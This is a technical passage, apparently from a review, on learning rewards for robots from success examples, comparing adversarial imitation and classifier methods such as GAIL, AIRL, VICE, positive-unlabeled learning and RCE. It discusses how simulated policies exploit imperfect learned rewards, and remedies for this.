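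1. The value of Z that minimises the discriminator's loss is the same sample-based estimate that guided cost learning uses.
2. At that value of Z, a gradient step on the discriminator's loss changes R in the same way as a step that makes the demonstrations more likely under the model.
3. The discriminator's log-odds equal R(τ) − log Z − log q(τ). Maximising their average therefore means maximising the learned reward plus the policy's entropy (a measure of how varied its behaviour is), which is the objective for the policy in guided cost learning.

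The equivalence holds only if the discriminator scores whole trajectories, the program can compute q(τ) and build it into the discriminator, and the policy's reward is the log-odds. An ordinary success classifier that scores single images, with log D as the reward, meets none of these conditions. VICE uses the log-odds as the reward and meets part of the second condition by including the probability of each action, but it scores single steps.

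With this special form, the learned reward can stay informative even when the policy matches the expert. Suppose an expert takes route A in 80% of trials and route B in 20%, and the policy has learned to do the same. An ordinary discriminator now gives both routes a score of 0.5, so its log-odds are 0 for both. The special discriminator also outputs 0.5, because subtracting log q(τ) from R − log Z gives 0 for both routes. But R − log Z itself is log 0.8 for route A and log 0.2 for route B, so the learned reward is still 1.39 higher for A. Finn and colleagues point out that the optimal learned reward doesn't depend on the policy.

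Whole trajectories turned out to be hard to learn from. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) tested the trajectory-based method on a simulated ant, where it scored 461 against the expert's 1,538. The paper's own method, AIRL, evaluates single steps and scored 1,239. VICE later adopted AIRL's discriminator, D = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a|s)).

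Scoring single steps changes what f means. When the policy matches the expert, D is one half everywhere, so exp(f) must equal the probability that the expert chooses action a in state s. f is therefore a good guide to which action is best in a given state. But the action probabilities sum to 1 in every state, so f can't be used to judge whether one state is better than another, as a success classifier should be.

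Fu, Luo and Levine addressed this by splitting f into a reward that depends only on the state and a second term that accounts for progress towards later rewards. They proved that the first part recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and a technical condition on how states connect holds. In one test, they disabled two of the ant's legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The new policy scored 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for a GAIL policy carried over unchanged.

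VICE inherits the special discriminator but not all of its protection. Setting D equal to the optimal discriminator for states and actions gives

f*(s, a) = log p_E(s, a) − log p_π(s).

Building π(a|s) into the discriminator removes the effect of how often the policy chooses an action, but not the effect of how often it visits the state. In the off-policy version of VICE, the policy itself supplies the actions paired with the success examples. If the action probabilities stay the same while the policy's time at the goal rises from 10% to 100%, the optimal f falls by 2.30, the same amount as the ordinary log-odds. So f converges to the log-probability of success only under the fixed state distribution that Fu and colleagues assume.

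### Three ways to turn D into a reward

Adversarial imitation methods differ in how they convert the discriminator's output into a reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) lists the common forms and the divergence each one minimises. The last column applies each form to the mug example.

| Reward | Sign | Divergence minimised | Reward at the goal when the policy is there 10%, 50% and 100% of the time |
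|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Always positive | Jensen–Shannon | 2.40, 1.10, 0.69 |
| log D | Always negative | One with no standard name | −0.10, −0.41, −0.69 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either | Reverse KL | 2.30, 0.69, 0 |

The first form is the one in GAIL. It comes straight from the GAN objective, in which the generator tries to minimise the average of log(1 − D) over its own samples. The third is the log-odds reward of AIRL and VICE, and its divergence takes one line to derive. With an optimal discriminator, the policy's average reward is

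Σ_s p_π(s) · log(p_E(s)/p_π(s)) = −KL(p_π‖p_E).

This is called the reverse KL divergence because the policy's distribution comes first. (The derivation needs an ordinary discriminator. *f-IRL* (2020) argues that AIRL, with π(a|s) built in, does not truly minimise this divergence between the distributions of states and actions.)

The forms also differ in emphasis. According to Chirra and colleagues, −log(1 − D) mainly rewards the policy for visiting states that it visits less often than the expert, log D mainly punishes it for states that it visits too often, and the log-odds do both equally. Chirra and colleagues then used a language model to search for new formulas. The best one outperformed all of these forms on tasks that were not used in the search, so the standard forms are evidently not the best possible.

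In all three, the reward for a real success falls as the policy gets better at producing it. The choice of formula affects how far the reward falls.

### When episodes vary in length

The sign of the reward matters when attempts can differ in length. If every attempt had 100 steps, adding 1 to the reward at each step would add 100 to every total and leave the ranking of policies unchanged. But many tasks end early, when the robot finishes or falls over, and the usual convention is that no reward follows. A reward that is positive at every step then favors policies that keep the attempt going, while a negative one favors policies that end it sooner.

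*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with three states. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal, where the attempt ends. A slower policy goes from the first state to the second, back to the first, to the second again, and then to the goal.

The move from the first state to the second makes up half of this policy's moves and half of the expert's, so an optimal discriminator gives it a score of 1/2. The final move makes up a quarter of the policy's moves and half of the expert's, so it scores 2/3. The step backwards scores 0. The formula −log(1 − D) turns these scores into rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the total reward is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the detour. The detour's total is higher because it includes the reward for the first move twice, and the formula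 can't give the step backwards a negative reward, even though the discriminator classifies that step perfectly.

log D has the opposite bias. Every step costs something, so a policy can do better by ending the attempt quickly, even by failing. The log-odds can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily recognises the policy's behaviour and the rewards are mostly negative, so the policy may learn to end attempts early before it has learned anything else. The basic success-classifier reward, log p(s), is also never positive and has the same bias as log D.

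A test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward without falling, shows how much a policy can achieve from the reward's sign alone. Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every input, so the policy received a reward of 0.69 for every step the robot stayed up. The policy reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed behavioural cloning, even though it had learned nothing from the demonstrations. A policy's success is therefore weak evidence that its learned reward is accurate.

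Their solution is to give the end of an attempt its own reward. When an attempt finishes, the program adds an absorbing state, which is marked with a flag and which the agent can never leave. It does this for both the expert's recordings and the policy's, so the discriminator can learn whether the expert ends attempts at that point. On two simulated robot-arm tasks where the goal was to finish quickly, the −log(1 − D) reward failed completely without absorbing states, despite 600 human demonstrations. The method with absorbing states learned both tasks.

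Discriminator-Actor-Critic draws its negative examples from a replay buffer without importance weights, as Singh and colleagues later did. On average, it needed about a tenth as much interaction with the environment as earlier adversarial imitation methods.

The absorbing state is harder to use with success examples because, unlike a demonstration, a photograph of a mug on a coaster doesn't show when the expert stopped. The designer has to either decide whether a success ends the attempt or make all attempts the same length.

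### Success examples are not demonstrations

A policy can match an expert's demonstrations because the expert also had to start at the beginning and reach the goal from there. Success examples show only the end. Under the constraints that Ho and Ermon place on occupancy measures, a policy must spend at least as much time in a state as its chance of starting there requires. If attempts start with the mug off the coaster and all the examples show it on the coaster, no policy can match the examples.

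Suppose an attempt lasts 100 steps and the robot needs at least 20 of them to reach the coaster. The best possible policy spends 80% of its time at the goal, where the optimal discriminator outputs 0.56, which gives a log-odds reward of 0.22. The other 20% of its states never appear among the success examples, so the discriminator scores them 0. The discriminator can therefore always distinguish the states on the way to the coaster from the examples, even though the policy is doing the task perfectly.

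The consequences depend on the reward. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't reach zero here, but it still falls as the policy spends more time at the goal, so it is lowest for the policy that gets there fastest and stays. With the log-odds reward, the reverse KL divergence is infinite for every policy, because every policy visits states that the examples don't contain. In theory, this reward therefore can't distinguish better policies from worse ones on such a task. Training can still work in practice because real networks output finite scores.

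It also works because those scores are not optimal. An optimal discriminator would have no false positives, but it would give 0 to every state on the way to the coaster, whether the mug was one centimetre away or fifty, so it would help the policy no more than a binary reward. A real network gives higher scores to images that look more like the examples, which is probably how VICE could guide a policy better than the true binary reward did. But generalising from successes to similar states also causes many false positives.

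In theory, VICE can avoid the mismatch. Fu and colleagues derive a separate version for each query, and under the ANY query the examples should match only the state in which the event first happens. A policy that travels to the goal could then match them perfectly. But the published algorithm trains its discriminator on every state the policy visits, including those on the way to the goal. Comparing only the states where the event happens would require knowing when it happens, and on a robot with no other sensor, the classifier is supposed to provide that information. The ALL query corresponds to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues say requires full demonstrations, although they also ran it with success states alone in their experiments.

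A policy can be trained to match a distribution without demonstrations. Ghasemipour and colleagues taught a simulated arm several pushing behaviours by specifying the distribution of states they wanted, with no expert and no reward function. *Braxlines* (2021), a software toolkit, offers the same approach with the log-odds as the reward. In both cases the designer chooses the target distribution and can include the states that the agent must pass through. A user who supplies photographs of finished tasks also specifies a target distribution, but no policy can produce it.

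### The classifier at equilibrium

If the policy matches the examples, D is 0.5 wherever the two overlap. Fu, Luo and Levine consider GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward for this reason. The final classifier in a retraining loop can have the same problem. A network that outputs 0.5 for every image is an optimal discriminator at equilibrium, but it doesn't distinguish a mug on a coaster from a mug on the floor.

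This doesn't matter for imitation, where only the policy is needed. It matters if someone wants to keep the classifier, for example to check the robot's work after training or to train a second policy. It can also matter during training if the system gives a reward only when the score is above 0.95. In the mug example, the optimal score drops below that level once the policy spends more than about 5% of its time at the goal, so the reward stops when the robot has only begun to succeed.

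A replay buffer delays this, because p_π in the formula becomes an average over the past policies in the buffer. If the buffer holds equal amounts of experience from policies that spent 0%, 10%, 50% and 100% of their time at the goal, the average is 40%, and the optimal score for a success is 0.71 instead of 0.50. The early policies' failures also stay in the buffer, and their optimal score is still 0. Importance weights would remove most of the old failures' influence and push the score for a success back towards 0.50.

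## When the policy's own successes are labelled as failures

The retraining loop labels every state the policy reaches as a failure. Early in training, nearly all of these labels are correct, but as the policy improves, more of them are wrong. If the mug is on the coaster in 40% of the states the policy visits, 40% of the negatives show a success.

Labelling the policy's successes as failures does little harm with an optimal discriminator, because the goal still scores higher than the other states the policy visits. But a real network is trained on a limited set of success examples, and it can reduce its loss further by learning any detail that distinguishes those examples from the policy's own successes. The policy's successes may then score as low as its failures, and the reward for finishing the task disappears.

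### What the wrong labels cost

In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) corrected the labels to measure the harm done by mislabelling successes. They used BabyAI, a simulated grid world where an agent follows written instructions, such as going to a yellow key, and sees only the seven-by-seven block of cells in front of it. They trained one group of agents with GAIL, using a discriminator that scored whole episodes. For a second group, they used the simulator's true reward to identify successful episodes and remove them from the negatives. The agents never received the true reward.

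The table gives average success rates over three runs. The last column shows a remedy that doesn't need the true reward.

| Task | Demonstrations (approximate) | GAIL | GAIL with successes removed from the negatives | Negatives with a wrong instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 2,000 | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Go to an object | 125,000 | 98.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Pick up an object | 5,500 | 60.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
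| Pick up an object | 354,000 | 98.2% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Put one object next to another | 3,900 | 26.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% |
| Put one object next to another | 250,000 | 94.9% | 97.4% | 99.3% |

With few demonstrations, the wrong labels lowered the success rate by 38 to 47 percentage points. With the full sets, they lowered it by less than three, probably because a network can't memorise 125,000 demonstrations as easily as 2,000. Robot users typically supply tens or hundreds of success examples, so their situation is closer to that of the small sets. The problem also appeared when the agent had only one instruction to follow. In that case, removing the successes from the negatives raised the success rate from 78.5% to 99.7% with the smallest set. However, the filtered negatives are also checked failures, so the discriminator receives true information about success that GAIL lacks. The gain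 therefore measures the value of correct labels, regardless of how wrong ones do harm.

The remedy in the last column pairs each of the agent's episodes with a different instruction, chosen at random. An episode that ends at the yellow key may be a success for its own instruction, but it is almost certainly a failure at picking up a blue box, so the label 0 is nearly always correct. However, the discriminator is never trained on the agent's episodes with their real instructions, and an agent could exploit its mistakes on those pairs. Żołna and colleagues therefore added a second discriminator, trained to distinguish finished demonstrations from unfinished ones.

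Another variant left out the agent's episodes entirely, so that every negative was a demonstration paired with a wrong instruction. On the hardest task with the full set of demonstrations, this reached only 53.1%, well below ordinary GAIL, apparently because the agent exploited the discriminator. Adding the unfinished demonstrations as negatives raised the result to 99.6%. This reward was never trained on the agent's behaviour, so on these tasks well-chosen near misses could replace policy negatives.

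Wrong instructions are available only when there are several tasks. For a single task, an earlier method mentioned by Żołna and colleagues leaves the policy's highest-scoring states out of the negatives, on the grounds that they are probably successes. But false positives that the policy exploits are also among the highest-scoring states, so this method would leave out the errors that the retraining loop is meant to correct.

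### Treating the policy's states as unlabeled

Xu and Denil keep all the policy's states in the training set but treat them as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures, rather than as failures. Training a classifier on known positives and an unlabeled mixture is called positive-unlabeled learning. It requires one extra number, the class prior η, the assumed share of successes in the mixture.

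Let P be the success examples, U the policy's states, and N the true failures among them. R¹ is the average loss for a label of 1, −log D, and R⁰ is the average loss for a label of 0, −log(1 − D). If someone had sorted the policy's states, the classifier could minimise

ηR¹(P) + (1 − η)R⁰(N).

Nobody has, so R⁰(N) is unknown. But a share η of U consists of successes and the rest of failures, which means that

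R⁰(U) = ηR⁰(P) + (1 − η)R⁰(N).

Solving for the last term and substituting it into the first formula gives a loss that needs only the examples and the unsorted states:

ηR¹(P) + R⁰(U) − ηR⁰(P).

The first term raises the scores of the success examples. The second lowers the score of everything the policy visits, as the ordinary loop does. The third cancels the part of that lowering that falls on successes. Minimising the loss separately for each state, as with the ordinary discriminator, gives an optimal score of

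D*(s) = η · p_E(s) / p_π(s),

up to a maximum of 1. This is Bayes' rule for the probability that a visited state is a success.

Suppose the policy spends 40% of its time in a single goal state, 30% in a fake success (say, the mug held just above the coaster), and 30% in ordinary failures. All the success examples show the goal state. The table compares the classifier's optimal scores. When all the policy's states count as negatives, there are as many of them as success examples.

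| Treatment of the policy's states | Goal | Fake that looks different | Goal and fake if they look identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| All negative | 0.71 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Unlabeled, η = 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Unlabeled, η = 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.29 |

With the correct prior, the goal keeps a score of 1 however often the policy reaches it, so it always exceeds a reward threshold such as 0.95. Treating the policy's states as unlabeled doesn't help with a fake success that looks identical to the goal on camera. The fake scores 0.57, the share of true successes among states that look like that (0.4 out of 0.7), and the reward doesn't favor the real ones.

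The derivation also assumes that the success examples are a representative sample of the policy's successes. If every photograph shows the mug's handle pointing right and the policy always leaves it pointing left, p_E is zero where the policy succeeds. A sufficiently precise classifier would then score those successes at 0, with or without the extra term.

### A floor under the loss

The difference R⁰(U) − ηR⁰(P) represents the loss on the true failures, which can't be negative. But an estimate of it from limited data can be negative, because −log(1 − D) has no upper limit. If the network memorises the examples and scores each at 0.999999, R⁰(P) is 13.8, and with η = 0.4 the third term subtracts 5.5 from the loss. The network can keep reducing its loss this way without learning anything about the policy's states.

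Xu and Denil therefore adopt a correction from earlier work on positive-unlabeled learning, which puts a floor under the difference:

ηR¹(P) + max(−β, R⁰(U) − ηR⁰(P)).

The slack β allows for noise in small batches, and was zero in five of their six settings. (Their paper also writes this formula out for GAIL, but with the expert and policy averages inside the maximum swapped. The general form given here is the correct one.)

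Once the difference reaches the floor, lowering the scores of the policy's states no longer reduces the loss. The floor therefore also removes the incentive to keep separating the policy's successes from the examples. In effect, the loss pushes the classifier to score a certain share of the policy's states as successes. The network's own tendencies determine which ones, as Xu and Denil acknowledge, and these can include fakes because the formula does not exclude them.

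Setting η too high makes this worse. In the example above, suppose η is 0.6 although only 40% of the visited states are successes. As the goal's score approaches 1, the third term grows large enough to offset whatever loss the fake adds, so the classifier is penalised no more for scoring a fake at 0.9 than for scoring it at 0. Setting η too low takes reward away from real successes.

### Walking, lifting and stacking

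Xu and Denil tested the idea on the three simulated tasks where policies had exploited their fixed reward model. They first modified GAIL and trained each method five times per task, using 50 expert demonstrations for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. The discriminator received only camera images, while the policy received exact positions, so any difference between the methods would come from the reward.

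On walking, every method came close to the expert. On lifting, plain GAIL overfitted from the beginning and the policy learned nothing. GAIL learned when the colours and cropping of the images were changed at random, which made memorising harder. The unlabeled version with the floor learned faster and finished close to the expert. On stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million steps. The unlabeled version did much better but still fell short of the expert.

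The most informative result comes from testing the discriminators during the lifting task. Xu and Denil held out some expert demonstrations and failed attempts from training, and tracked how often each discriminator classified their states as successes. Both GAIL's discriminator and the unlabeled version accepted close to 0% of the states from held-out failures. But as training went on, GAIL's discriminator accepted fewer and fewer of the held-out expert states while still accepting the demonstrations it had trained on, because it had memorised those demonstrations. The unlabeled version accepted 100% of both the held-out and the training expert states throughout.

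The wrong labels produced false negatives here, and treating the states as unlabeled prevented them. The evidence on false positives is weaker. The held-out failures were a fixed collection, so a discriminator could reject all of them and still accept a false success that the current policy had just discovered. As the policy improved, the unlabeled version classified a growing share of the policy's states as successes, ending near the assumed η of 0.5. Xu and Denil count this as correct behaviour, but the loss pushes the share towards η anyway, so a share near η doesn't show that the discriminator classified the right states as successes.

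A second set of experiments is more directly relevant to exploitation. These kept the fixed reward model and used a discriminator to filter its rewards. The discriminator was trained with the reward-annotated states as positives and the policy's own states as unlabeled examples. The policy received the predicted reward only where the discriminator's score exceeded 0.5. In the three exploits described earlier, the filter removed the reward when the walker stopped moving and when the gripper left the camera's view, and it detected the blocked camera as an unfamiliar state.

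Xu and Denil also trained the same filter with the policy's states labelled as negatives. On lifting, the predicted reward was far too high without a filter and far too low with the all-negative filter, and policies trained in these two ways performed about equally badly. Only the policy trained using the unlabeled filter with the floor matched one trained on the true reward. On stacking, the all-negative filter produced similar performance at first but worse performance later, while the unlabeled filter led to the best possible performance. Ordinary retraining can therefore suppress exploitation but lose much of the benefit, because it also suppresses the reward for success.

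### A class prior that should move

These results depend on choosing η well. On lifting, a low η made the discriminator classify everything as failure, a high one made it classify everything as success, and 0.5 gave the best policy. For the modified GAIL, Xu and Denil chose 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. These values are hard to read as estimates of how often the policy succeeded, since stacking was the hardest task and has the highest value. They came from a search over settings, which on a real robot would require another way of measuring success.

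The true share also rises during training, from almost zero to most of the policy's states, though a replay buffer slows the rise by mixing in old failures. If η stays at 0.5, the prior is five times too high when the policy spends 10% of its time at the goal, and in theory the loss then no longer penalises fakes. The prior is correct when the policy spends 50% of its time there. At 100%, the goal's score falls to 0.5, the same as with an ordinary discriminator. The lifting probe used a constant η of 0.5, and the held-out failures still scored near 0 from the start, so a prior that is too high isn't always harmful in practice.

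Xu and Denil suggest a schedule for η, or a running estimate of it, as future work. But an estimate based on the same images would count the fake as a success if it looked identical to the goal. The estimated share of successes would then be 70% instead of 40%, and the optimal score for both the goal and the fake would rise from 0.57 to 1.

### Positive-unlabeled learning since 2025

A fixed prior is easier to defend when the data are fixed too. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (Yang and Pajarinen, 2025) uses the loss with a floor to learn, from recorded experience alone, which goals a robot can reach from which states. Goals that the robot reached later in the same recording are positives. Random pairs of states and goals are unlabeled, because some of them are reachable even though the robot never tried. The share of reachable pairs stays constant because the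 recordings never change. The classifier selects training data for the policy and does not supply a reward. It improved performance on six simulated manipulation tasks, by nearly 50% on one task with a robotic hand.

Language-model training has the same labelling problem. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026) take one answer per prompt from a large model as the positive example. A small model then produces several answers, which they treat as unlabelled because some may be just as good. The small model scores each of these using the large model's answer as a reference, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In tests on writing, mathematics and image captioning, this worked better than imitating the large model's answers or having the large model judge each candidate.

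This method avoids choosing η because it weights each answer by how its score compares with that of the large model's answer. Kou and colleagues prove that the weights preserve the order of the scores. But those scores come from the small model, so a wrong answer that it rates highly will also get a high weight.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, question the assumption that the positives are representative. They learn a reward from user behaviour, such as copying an answer. A user who doesn't copy an answer may still be satisfied with it, so uncopied answers can't all be treated as negatives. People also copy good factual answers far more often than good conversational replies. Standard positive-unlabeled methods give wrong results here because they use a single class prior, which doesn't account for this difference.

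Wang and colleagues model a copy as the product of two hidden variables, whether the user liked the answer and whether the user was inclined to act. A separate network estimates the probability of each, and together the networks divide the uncopied answers into probable likes and dislikes. The researchers prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if these probabilities are correct. The probabilities are hard to estimate because answers that people rarely copy may be bad or may be of a kind that nobody copies. The researchers tested the method on three datasets with known ratings by hiding the ratings and simulating the users' behaviour, and found that it learned accurate reward models.

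Success examples for robots could have the same bias. A user photographing a tidy room may take most pictures at eye level, even if the lower shelves are equally tidy.

### Predicting future success directly

Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, show that success examples can't determine how likely a state is to be a success. By Bayes' rule,

p(success | s) = p_U(s | success) · p_U(success) / p_U(s),

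where p_U(s) is how often the user visited state s, counting the visits that ended in failure. The examples reveal only the first factor. Suppose half the photographs show a cup on a high shelf and half show one on a low shelf. If the user tried both shelves equally often, they are equally good. If 90% of the attempts were on the high shelf, an attempt on the low one was nine times as likely to succeed. The photographs would be the same in both cases.

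Any method that learns from success examples therefore needs an assumption about how often the user visited each state. VICE in effect assumes that the user visited states as often as the policy does, an assumption that Eysenbach and colleagues say earlier papers never stated. The positive-unlabeled formula η · p_E(s)/p_π(s) relies on the same assumption, which fails when the person and the robot have different abilities. Suppose the high shelf appears in 80% of the examples but only 5% of the robot's states, while the low shelf appears in 20% of both. The density ratio is 16 for the high shelf and 1 for the low shelf, so the robot gets far more reward for the shelf it can barely reach.

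Their method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), makes the same assumption by default but doesn't learn a separate reward. Its classifier C(s, a) predicts whether the policy will reach a success in the future, with later successes counting for less, and the policy chooses the actions that C scores highest. Each update has three parts:

1. The classifier trains towards a label of 1 on the success examples, with a small weight of 1 − γ, where γ is the discount per step (0.99 in the experiments).
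2. For each recorded move from one state to the next, the program computes the odds w = C/(1 − C) at the next state.
3. The classifier trains towards a label of γw/(1 + γw) on the earlier state, with a weight of 1 + γw.

If the next state has odds of 0, the earlier state gets a label of 0, as in the retraining loop. Odds of 1 give a label of about 0.5, and odds of 9 give about 0.9. So the label of a state the policy has visited depends on the next state's odds, rather than being a failure by default.

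The mug example shows what this changes. If the policy spends a share x of its time at the goal and the mug stays on the coaster, the optimal odds o at the goal satisfy

o = (1 − γ)/x + γo,

so o = 1/x. The goal's score therefore falls exactly as it does with an ordinary discriminator. But a state from which the policy reliably reaches the goal in 20 steps has odds of 0.99²⁰/x, or 82% of the goal's, whatever x is. The whole scale falls together and the policy can still tell which way to go. An ordinary optimal discriminator would score every state on the way at 0.

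Eysenbach and colleagues observed a related effect in a navigation task with two groups of success states. A policy trained on evenly spread data went straight to the nearer group. When training kept collecting new data from the current policy, frequent visits lowered the nearer group's scores, and the final policy visited both groups. They argue that this can be desirable. If nothing is known about which states the user visits, the cautious choice is a policy that does well under the worst possible assumption. They prove that such a policy minimises the squared Hellinger distance between its own state distribution and that of the examples. Lowering the scores of success states the policy visits often pushes it towards that minimum.

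The main comparison used seven simulated manipulation tasks, each with 200 success examples and five runs per method. RCE outperformed VICE and all the other baselines on all seven. On two of the tasks, picking an object from a bin and hammering a nail, no baseline made any progress. The best baseline was SQIL, which gives a reward of 1 to the success examples and 0 to everything else. It made progress only on the two easiest tasks. RCE performed about as well with only 20 examples on a pushing task and only one on a drawer-opening task.

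The baselines may not have performed as well as they could. Eysenbach and colleagues ran Xu and Denil's method with η = 0.5 on every task, although its performance depends heavily on η. They gave Discriminator-Actor-Critic absorbing states and a gradient penalty, which keeps a discriminator's output smooth, but their version of VICE had neither. To check their implementations, they confirmed that all the baselines could solve a simple reaching task.

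The seven tasks also gave the classifier numerical measurements instead of camera images, so a policy couldn't earn reward by hiding an object from the camera. Three further tasks used images. All the methods made some progress on the two that involved reaching for an object, and RCE learned fastest. Only RCE made progress on the third, clearing an object off a table. Every method failed on image versions of the harder tasks.

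RCE also doesn't provide a reliable success detector. Eysenbach and colleagues report that its probabilities are poorly calibrated even when the policy works well. The usual safeguard against overestimation is to use the lower of two networks' predictions, but on the bin-picking task the predictions were too low, so they used the higher one. This substantially improved performance, but it also makes it easier for a false positive from a single network to influence the policy.

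## When the classifier separates the two sets too easily

The retraining loop relies on an imperfect classifier, because a perfect one would give the policy no guidance on the way to the goal. The easier it is to tell the success examples from the policy's states, the less guidance the trained classifier gives. If the policy is still far from the goal, the classifier can become certain and give all the policy's states the same low score. If the two sets differ in an irrelevant detail, such as the lighting, the classifier can separate them by that detail and ignore the task.

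### Why a certain classifier gives no guidance

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, studied why image generators get worse updates as their discriminators improve. They trained a generator for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze it, and trained a discriminator from scratch against it. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 updates. It reached 100% even against the generator trained for 25 passes, whose images looked remarkably good.

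They explain this geometrically. An image with thousands of pixels is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, but realistic images probably occupy only a thin sheet of that space. A generator's images occupy another thin sheet, because the random noise it starts from has far fewer dimensions than an image. Two such sheets almost never coincide over any distance, just as two curves drawn at random on paper cross at single points instead of running along each other. A discriminator can therefore output 1 on one sheet and 0 on the other almost everywhere.

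Arjovsky and Bottou proved that such a discriminator exists and that its gradient is zero at almost every point of both sheets. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then at its maximum, log 2, however close the sheets are, so a generator can improve a great deal without changing it. In their experiments, the gradient reaching the generator shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude over 4,000 discriminator updates.

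A policy doesn't use the discriminator's gradient, but it has an equivalent problem. It learns by comparing rewards, and if every state it visits has the same reward c, no action looks better than any other. The expected policy update is then proportional to

c · E[∇ log π(a|s)] = 0,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's weights. The average is zero because the action probabilities always sum to 1. (This assumes that all attempts have the same length.)

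Using log D as the reward doesn't solve this. Two states that score 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁰ now get rewards that differ by 4.6, so the reward is no longer flat. But both states have the label 0 and a loss of practically zero, so nothing in the training data determines which should score higher, and the policy would be following arbitrary differences produced by the network's weights.

In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on adversarial imitation, using a simulated humanoid that learned to walk from motion recordings. They paused the policy after 0.5, 2 and 5 million samples and retrained the discriminator each time. The discriminator reached perfect accuracy within 75 updates, and its scores for the policy's motions fell to zero.

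Yet the same kind of discriminator, trained in the usual alternation with the policy, did teach the humanoid to walk, with results comparable to those of a method that learns a fixed reward in advance. Diwan and colleagues say it is unclear why adversarial methods work as well as they do. They suggest that the discriminator may never become perfect because the policy keeps changing its inputs. If so, the risk depends on how well the discriminator learns to separate the two sets between policy updates. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025), a review, describes the risk as especially high early in training, when the policy's behaviour is still very different from the recordings.

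### Flat and misleading rewards in VICE

In *MURAL*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) looked for this problem in the retraining loop. One of their tasks was a small maze with a zigzag corridor, where the agent started in the top left corner and the success examples were in the bottom right. The classifier received only the agent's two coordinates, so the researchers could map its score at every point.

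An ordinary classifier trained to convergence drew a sharp boundary somewhere between the policy's states and the successes, and it scored every state on the policy's side close to zero. The reward was then no more informative than a binary one, so the policy had to find the goal by chance.

The standard ways to stop a classifier from becoming too certain are weight decay, which penalises large weights, and early stopping, which ends training before the loss reaches its minimum. Both made the scores vary more smoothly across the maze. But the highest scores no longer marked the goal accurately, and the reward had misleading local optima, places that score higher than their surroundings. A smooth function of the coordinates tends to rise as the straight-line distance to the goal shrinks, but the agent has to follow the corridor. A spot just across a wall from the goal can therefore score well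 even though the agent would have to move away from the goal before it could reach it.

Such a state acts much like a false positive, and the policy gets stuck there if the classifier scores it higher than the states the policy must pass through to leave. A regulariser that fixes a flat reward can therefore create new states for the policy to exploit.

The same thing happened on a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ball and raise it to a point high above the table. Li and colleagues mapped the scores at several heights and again found that the ordinary classifier had a sharp boundary with no slope leading up to the target. Their plots of the states each policy visited showed that VICE's policy had got stuck. Its reward favoured states that were close to the successes in horizontal position, even if they were wrong in other ways.

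Retraining should eventually lower the score of a trap. Li and colleagues agree that the procedure would converge to the correct solution, but attribute the problem to the rewards it gives before then. They fit the classifier twice for each state, once with the state labelled a success and once labelled a failure, and combine the two fits so that rarely visited states keep a score near 0.5 instead of dropping to 0. This method learned faster than VICE across seven simulated tasks, with five runs per task.

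None of these classifiers saw a camera image. They received positions and other measurements, so they had little irrelevant detail to use.

### Shortcut features

A shortcut feature is a detail that separates the success examples from the policy's data but has nothing to do with success. If a user photographs the finished task in the morning and the robot practises in the afternoon, the classifier can separate the two sets by the direction of the shadows alone.

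*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) explains why a discriminator relies more on shortcuts as training goes on. Early in training, the agent fails and the expert succeeds, so the discriminator can tell them apart by relevant features, such as whether the block is in the air. As the agent improves, these features stop distinguishing the two, but the shortcuts still do. The discriminator therefore comes to depend on the shortcuts, and the reward becomes less informative.

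If the classifier relies on a shortcut such as the brightness of the room or the colour of the gripper, no behaviour will earn the robot the missing reward, because it cannot change either one. An image generator can respond to a shortcut by changing its images, since it controls every pixel.

The main experiments used simulated robot arms, camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. On a simple task, lifting a red block, a version of GAIL scored about 165 out of 200. Żołna and colleagues then put two more blocks on the table, which the robot could ignore. GAIL's score dropped to about 30, while behavioural cloning did about as well as before.

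The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of each of the 100 demonstrations. Żołna and colleagues confirmed this by starting the agent's practice attempts from the same block positions, so that the discriminator could no longer use them to identify the agent. The agent then performed much better. They also tested the discriminator on 25 new demonstrations, and it classified them as the agent's attempts. Xu and Denil found the same decline on held-out successes.

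Changing the gripper from light to dark between the demonstrations and the agent's practice also hurt GAIL. This difference is realistic because robots get scratched and worn after someone records the demonstrations.

Żołna and colleagues measured the harm from a complete shortcut by replacing the discriminator with a rule that gave every demonstration frame a reward of 1 and every agent frame a reward of 0. On the simple lifting task, agents still earned about half as much as they did with a good reward, probably because the demonstrations were also in the replay buffer. With the extra blocks on the table, the agents learned nothing.

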